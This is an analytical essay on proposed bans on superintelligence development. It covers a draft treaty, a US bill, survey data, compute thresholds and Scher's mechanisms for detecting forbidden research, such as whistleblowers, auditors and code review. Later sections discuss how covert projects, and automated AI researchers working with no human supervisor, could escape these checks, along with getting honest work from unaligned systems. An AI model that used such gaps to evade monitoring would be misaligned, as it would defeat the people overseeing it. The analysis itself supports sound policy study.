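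The US government has since made the vocabulary more confusing. An executive order of 29 September directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in certain official documents, as STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) explains. The Department of Justice's Super Intelligence Task Force deals with ordinary AI that businesses use today. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs to define the term itself.

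The treaty avoids most of these disputes because it limits the amount of training, which a developer can calculate beforehand. The limit forbids many models that nobody regards as superintelligent, and it might permit a dangerous one built by an unusually efficient method. But a speed limit also forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. The lack of a good definition is therefore not a decisive objection to every ban, though it is a serious objection to long prison sentences for a breach that a developer could not have recognised. It is also a reason to reserve the heaviest penalties for breaches of a measurable limit.

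### Would rivals continue?

The treaty's drafters largely accept this objection to a ban by one country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about everyone else, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore consider a global agreement necessary. These estimates date from 2025 and cover only the time others would need to reach the existing frontier. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to develop superintelligence after that.

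The American bill would pause domestic development immediately, while the State Department and the new department sought agreements abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause on these terms. His side can reply that a government is more believable when it asks others to stop if it has already stopped its own companies. That is plausible, but the United States would also have made its main concession before the talks began.

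Roll Call reports that President Xi Jinping of China was on a state visit to Washington when the bill appeared. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

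According to Axios, the visit led the two governments to agree to hold talks on AI. They need such talks before they can agree on inspections, but they have not announced any shared limit on training. The treaty's drafters wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. Trump's remarks suggest that this was still true of the United States in September 2026. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, two states will both hold back if each thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough and trusts the other, and a president who regards superintelligence as a prize to win meets neither condition.

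The treaty could be negotiated in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about serious incidents. Later stages could add measures such as inspections, but countries may never agree on them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to agree on inspections for decades.

### Would less careful people take over?

A ban might stop law-abiding developers and leave the field to secretive ones. Kris Yotam's wiki records the fear that excessive restrictions would encourage unregulated underground research. He Jiankui's experiment shows that one determined scientist can ignore a norm that nearly everyone else accepts.

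Training a frontier model is currently harder to hide than an embryo experiment, because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The treaty's drafters also think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. An underground group could not advertise jobs, rent a large data centre or publish. These obstacles would probably slow it considerably. They would hinder small-scale research less, and such research may eventually be enough if methods keep improving.

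A government could also leave the treaty openly. Because the treaty would let the world's chips keep running existing models under supervision, a government that expelled the inspectors and seized a data centre with 100,000 chips could pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Other countries would have only that long to notice, agree on a response and carry it out, and the drafters concede that this might be too short. They considered decommissioning chips and chip factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but chose a milder plan to keep the benefits of existing AI.

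The draft bans rely on enforcement by treaty members, who would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to other means of disrupting a prohibited project. The drafters compare this with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. The more forceful measures could start a war, especially against a nuclear power, and a threat of force would not deter a violation if nobody believed it. The treaty is therefore most convincing while both leading powers want it to survive.

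### The cost of delay

Opponents also fear that a ban would slow science and hold back useful automation. The treaty's drafters admit that it would mean giving up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible but accept that the restrictions within AI might have to be fairly broad. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

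Exceptions for specific applications would preserve some of these benefits, though perhaps fewer than supporters suggest. A hospital may use a general language model to summarise patients' records, and a better general model would improve the summaries. Under the treaty, the hospital could keep its present model or buy one designed for medicine, but nobody would be allowed to train the next general model.

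Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the probability of disaster and on how much a pause would reduce it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent a quarter of those deaths, so that each year of delay would result in 15 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. A pause that eliminated this risk would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lasted less than about 53 years. If the pause only halved the risk, the limit would be about 27 years. If the risk were 1% and the pause eliminated it, the limit would be just over five years.

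These inputs are guesses, and the calculation ignores future generations and the other harms and benefits of AI. But it shows why intelligent people disagree so strongly. Someone who accepts the drafters' view that even a 10% risk is unacceptable can support a halt lasting decades, but such a halt is hard to justify for someone who puts the risk at 1% or thinks researchers would learn little during a pause.

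A less restrictive plan would be to continue for now and pause when systems become more dangerous. The drafters reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. This is a good argument for stopping early, but it applies at almost any date, so it can't show that this year is the right time.

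Others would accept a short pause and use AI to speed up alignment research. The drafters think this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they would not rely on it. An early AGI might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and an AGI capable of doing so would be more dangerous to create. People would also have to trust its research, so it would need to be aligned already, or they would need a way to get honest work from an unaligned system. The objection is strongest against systems that work on their own and weaker where people can check each result, as they can with a mathematical proof.

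### Could governments abuse the powers?

Governments would enforce the treaty by tracking chips, monitoring training and interviewing researchers. The drafters accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. Narrow legal authority, control by several countries and openness about how officials use the powers could reduce the risk of misuse.

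The comparison is fair if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would start now, long before the benefit. Existing surveillance is also a mixed precedent, since people can cite it to show that democracies survive such powers or that governments rarely give them back.

The American bill would give the secretary of the new department exclusive power to set and update the criteria for advanced AI, according to The News International. The department would also grant the charters that companies need to operate. A president could choose a secretary who favoured political allies, or who set requirements that only the largest companies could afford. An independent board would give scientific advice, but advice alone would not stop such a secretary. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring published reasons for each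 refusal and a quick appeal to a court, much as the judges in Bernstein's case wanted for encryption licences.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety campaign group, praised the bill's sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had urged a verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi. A person can therefore believe superintelligence is dangerous and want binding international limits, but still reject this bill.

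### Polls and surveys

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because the 64% includes people who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety, it fits the 2025 statement better than the American bill. The institute campaigns for the policy that the answers support, and it didn't ask respondents to weigh a ban against slower medical progress or a Chinese lead in AI.

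AI researchers are more divided. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could eventually outperform people at every task, and to assign probabilities to possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The treaty's drafters report that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

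Wording affected the answers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered each version, but the gap still suggests that many had no settled estimate.

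Only about 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also three years old, and AI systems have improved greatly since. Even so, its results are far from a consensus that superintelligence will be safe, so the prohibition in the 2025 statement would remain in force.

These survey results do not show that researchers support a ban, however. In the same survey, when asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose a slower pace than the current one, and slightly more chose a faster one. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still think the benefits justify the risk, or that a ban would fail.

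None of this shows that people would obey a ban. Most people could not train a frontier model, so they would give up nothing by obeying one. It would be more informative to poll the few thousand people with the necessary skills on whether they would stop, move abroad or report a colleague who carried on. Some employees of AI companies have publicly endorsed the American bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. They are too few to represent their colleagues, but a ban would depend heavily on people in their position, who might be the first to learn of a secret project.

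## Whether forbidden AI research could be detected

A ban relies on employees to report secret projects because inspectors could probably find a large training run but could easily miss research on algorithms. The largest runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At the speeds used in the earlier examples, a run of that size would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The doctoral student needs only eight chips, perhaps for only a few days.

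### Finding a large training run

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks, that data centres and their power sources are visible. An agreement could also oblige the owners to produce logs of how the centres were used. Chips can be traced too. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, some need its permission, and others need rules about the chips.

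Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what it is being used for, because the draft treaty would let people keep running existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent checks on any use of thousands of chips for several months. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but a determined government could probably defeat the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it. The study is a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has yet tried the whole system.

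Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. An article in Lawfare argues that confidential computing, a commercial security technology, is probably enough to start with, and that a method piloted by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic could work at scale today. But a pilot with a willing company doesn't show that the method would work against a government that wanted to cheat.

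*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 survey by the blogger David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could confirm that a building was idle, but they couldn't yet confirm that it was running only approved models. If that is right, the draft treaty's promise to keep existing AI available depends on unfinished tools, and a halt this year would be far more disruptive than its drafters hope.

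Daley draws a warning from the 1963 nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the intrusive inspections needed to check for underground tests, so the treaty did not ban those tests. Governments could make the same compromise on AI by restricting large training runs and ignoring research on algorithms. How much this would weaken the restrictions depends on how much progress comes from small experiments.

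### The computing behind past ideas

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The developers had used all of them in these two models or their direct predecessors.

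For each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Training the models in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could repeat that training in about three and a half hours.

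Half of the 36 innovations took no more than about 10²¹ operations, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, eight of them would reach 10²¹ operations in about 3.6 days, but would need about 99 years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵. A rule that caught every large training run could therefore still miss half of the research that makes later runs cheaper.

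Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers used the equivalent of about 480 H100s to test one method of splitting a model across many chips. That experiment would have exceeded a limit on cluster size but not a limit on total operations.

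Barnett's estimates could be wrong in either direction. Papers seldom report failed experiments, so the true totals were higher. But these researchers had plenty of chips, and people working under a cap would waste fewer. His table gives hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Twelve of the other 13 took more than 10²¹ operations, so the finding about eight chips probably overstates what small groups can do. The sample also omits the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining.

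Recent innovations have used more computing. All eight from 2024 used at least 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s could have done the training for the smallest in ten days and for the largest in almost four years. Excluding the nine innovations that used almost no computing, the computing used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, which inspectors would have a much better chance of finding. However, part of the growth probably came from researchers using more chips because they had them.

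### Whether small experiments are enough

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry reports that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Because a method that works on eight chips may fail on 8,000, researchers have to test promising ideas with more computing power, which makes their work easier to detect.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found experimental support for this. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements and added estimates from other research, but could account for only a less than hundredfold gain at small scale.

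Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that matter more as models grow. One was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

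These results are encouraging for enforcement, because someone who discovers such a method in secret needs a large cluster to get most of the benefit. But the transformer's inventors discovered it with eight chips, and a small group could find something similarly valuable and pass it to a government or company with many more. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to models trained with about 100,000 times as many.

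### How quickly a threshold loses its force

Better training methods also weaken the limits on large runs. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed for the draft treaty, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. That rate is based on models released up to 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher but vary widely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic progress improves efficiency by a factor of two to six a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, but its different methods produced results from no improvement to a factor of fifty. Epoch AI reviewed published estimates, which ranged from 1.1 to 300, and made a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might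 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how the data are averaged, and predicts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of two to 200.

The lowest recent figure comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that such training became about 1.6 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2026. This figure leaves out two large sources of progress because the contest fixes the data and model size. The contest's results also show that people with the student's equipment can keep finding better methods, although its founder expects some of the tricks to fail on larger models.

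The table shows what each central figure would mean for a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Wait until eight H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's contest figure | 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | About 10 years |
| The treaty's drafters | 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About 4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | About 2.6 years |
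| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10²³ | 2 years |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2.5 × 10²² | About 1.5 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up to an ability that someone else has already reached. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a version of Llama 3 that performed no better took about 31 million on superior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if they were quite inaccurate.

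Catching up is what matters for a threshold meant to keep a known danger out of reach. But the last column of the table is probably too pessimistic for a ban that worked, because it is based on researchers continuing to improve their methods at the present rate. Article VIII of the draft treaty would forbid much of that research.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In a June 2026 paper, Scher asks how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden research. He and Barnett both work at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so they have a reason to want such checks to be possible. But much of what they report is awkward for their proposal, which makes those findings more credible. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and he considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

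He leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. As possible offenders, he considers secret government projects, known companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or small groups who continue the research out of conviction. His 28 mechanisms fall into four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small or loyal teams |
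| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, review of research plans and papers | Organisations that never declare themselves |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods, on training data and on what people ask models to do | Chips that inspectors don't know about |
| The spread of knowledge and AI | 3 | Stopping the development or spread of AI that can do AI research | Software is easy to copy |

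The catalogue is a feasibility study. Most of the mechanisms have precedents in other fields, but a precedent shows only that people have accepted something similar, sometimes for a much easier job. Scher notes, for example, that American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening people. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks.

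#### Whistleblowers

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. Governments would set up secure, anonymous reporting channels, pay for information and perhaps offer asylum to informants and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could start such a programme quickly, and it would intrude on almost nobody's privacy.

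Whistleblowing is more likely to expose forbidden research when more people know about it. If each of 200 people on a project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%. For a team of ten, it would be about 10%. A student working alone has no colleagues, so nobody could report her until she showed someone her results.

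The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a reason not to rely on this arithmetic. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet no insider gave Western governments proof until 1989. People in a closed state may all stay silent for the same reasons, so their chances of reporting are not independent. A cash reward is also of little use to someone who cannot leave the country.

#### Resident auditors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests similarly stationing auditors at AI companies that could easily move into forbidden research. The auditors could talk to staff every day and notice a team whose work nobody could explain. They would also see trade secrets that a foreign government might want.

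The nearest existing example of outside inspectors is METR's six staff at Anthropic. Each company in the White House Accord also agreed to hire an external auditor, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. These outsiders check whether models are safe, not whether engineers are pursuing an idea that the law forbids. Judging an idea is harder than inspecting a reactor, because two experts may disagree about whether a new training method is a real advance.

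A less strict version would require companies to keep records and hand over selected ones when inspectors ask. It would be easier to introduce but would provide weaker evidence, because the companies write the records themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisory board, similarly concludes that reports from developers do not replace outside oversight.

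#### Automated code review

Auditors could not read everything at a company with thousands of engineers. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all the code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It could report to inspectors only that a file seems to contain a new training algorithm, without showing them anything else. Developers could adapt some of the automated tools that programmers already use to look for bugs and security holes.

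Forbidden research would be rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes to its code in a year and 20 of them involve forbidden research. A reviewing system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,018 alarms, of which 18 would be real. Inspectors could examine that many, about three a day, but each false alarm might expose confidential work to an outsider. They would also need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that the review was honest, and there is no proven way to check either.

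#### Review of training on monitored chips

Scher sees particular value in checking the methods used in training on monitored chips. A secret group might find a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and under a treaty inspectors would be watching nearly all of those. The inspectors, or an automated system that protected trade secrets, would compare each run's code with known methods. If a method was unfamiliar, inspectors would ask where it came from.

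This check relies on the finding that a few of the most valuable improvements give their full benefit only at large scale. It could stop anyone from using the student's result to train a much larger model on declared chips, though it would not stop her experiment. But it covers only the chips inspectors know about, and it becomes less useful as better methods reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. Like most checks on what chips are doing, it also needs more development.

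#### Review before research and publication

Organisations would also register their research plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Registration would mainly prevent accidents, and would also make it harder for an offender to claim ignorance. Scher cites American laws on nuclear secrets and on patents that affect national security as precedents for reviewing publications. In the United States, a rule that stopped the student from publishing her code would face the free-speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised about encryption.

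Scher warns that governments could misuse several of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk is greatest with software that monitors researchers' computers and with secure workplaces that exclude personal devices. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by limiting checks to very large uses of computing, but those checks would miss most research on algorithms.

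### How many researchers would carry on?

Detection matters less if few people break the rule. Scher expects criminal penalties and social stigma to cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law. He gives no data from a comparable ban.

If his upper figure were right and progress were proportional to effort, efficiency gains would fall from threefold a year to about 12% a year. It would then take about 42 years, instead of four, before eight H100s could train in a year a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today. That calculation overstates the ban's effect, since the people who carried on might be unusually able or determined, and the first few researchers on a problem often contribute more than the last few. A government could also increase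 its effort because its rivals had stopped, much as the Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme around the time it signed the convention.

The small number of experts, which Scher puts in the tens of thousands, would make inspection easier. Interviewing 20,000 researchers twice a year would take about 220 inspectors if each did four interviews a week for 46 weeks. A group of large countries could afford that. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

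The benefit of the interviews is less clear. Baker and colleagues point out that it depends on whether people can lie without being caught. Most of the 20,000 would be innocent, and having to account for their work to an official twice a year might push some of them out of permitted research.

### Secret state projects

Secret data centres are the hardest problem in Scher's analysis. A government can pay for one without leaving commercial records, put it on a military base and promise its staff protection from foreign prosecutors. A modest data centre might be enough for research, even if training a frontier model afterwards required a far larger one.

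Barnett notes that even states with no forbidden research to hide may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military sites or classified programmes. A rival cannot tell whether a refusal protects an ordinary military secret or a forbidden project, so each side may continue its own research as a precaution.

Arms control precedents are mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. In Iraq, inspectors visited the declared part of a nuclear complex for years while secret enrichment work went on nearby. Nuclear inspectors also had scarce material to look for, whereas a forbidden AI project would use chips physically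 identical to those in legal data centres.

Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top AI researchers without anyone noticing. This is plausible as long as their colleagues know them and follow their work. In 1942 Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he correctly inferred that there was a secret bomb project. But under a general ban, researchers everywhere would stop publishing on the forbidden topics, so their silence would no longer show who had joined a secret project and who had changed fields.

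American and Chinese experts have begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some verification methods are more mature than others and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. Neither government has yet agreed to be inspected, but IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

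### When AI does the research

Several of these checks depend on people doing the research. Unlike the student, an AI system running the same experiments would have no supervisor, no thesis to submit and no career to lose. It could not be recruited away from a university, and colleagues would not wonder what it was working on. Scher wrote in June 2026 that companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, though people were still important to that work.

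In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that AI able to do AI research could end governments' ability to restrain the technology. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. If the model could also find better algorithms, it could reduce the computing power needed to train its successors, and restrictions on human researchers would do little to prevent this.

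Deleting the model would not restore the situation before it was trained, because a company might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Ordinary training produces many copies, and the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore wants governments to be ready to stop training before such a model exists, even if the model itself could do no direct harm.

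Forbidden research would be hardest to detect if AI systems could make progress mostly by thinking and writing code. If they also need large experiments to find out which ideas work, they will need large clusters, which inspectors can look for. Epoch AI considers it plausible that the need for large experiments will limit progress, but it finds the evidence weak and sees ways automated researchers might get around the limit. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the existence of such a limit, but were tiny by current standards.

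Automation could help enforcement, because governments can monitor an AI system far more closely than a person without violating anybody's rights. Many companies already screen what users ask their models to do, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list of forbidden uses. But it would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covers every chip, and screening would not affect a capable model running on chips outside the system.

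Barnett admits that nobody knows how capable a system would have to be, or how many chips would have to go untracked, to make restraint impossible. He concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes his warning hard to test, since it is consistent with restraint becoming impossible next year or remaining possible for decades.

The measures he recommends now are much milder than a ban: governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund research on monitoring and require developers to report what their models can do. These measures would also help a government that only wanted to license large training runs. They would be less useful to one that relied mainly on liability or on companies' own safety reports, and none of them would detect the student's eight chips.
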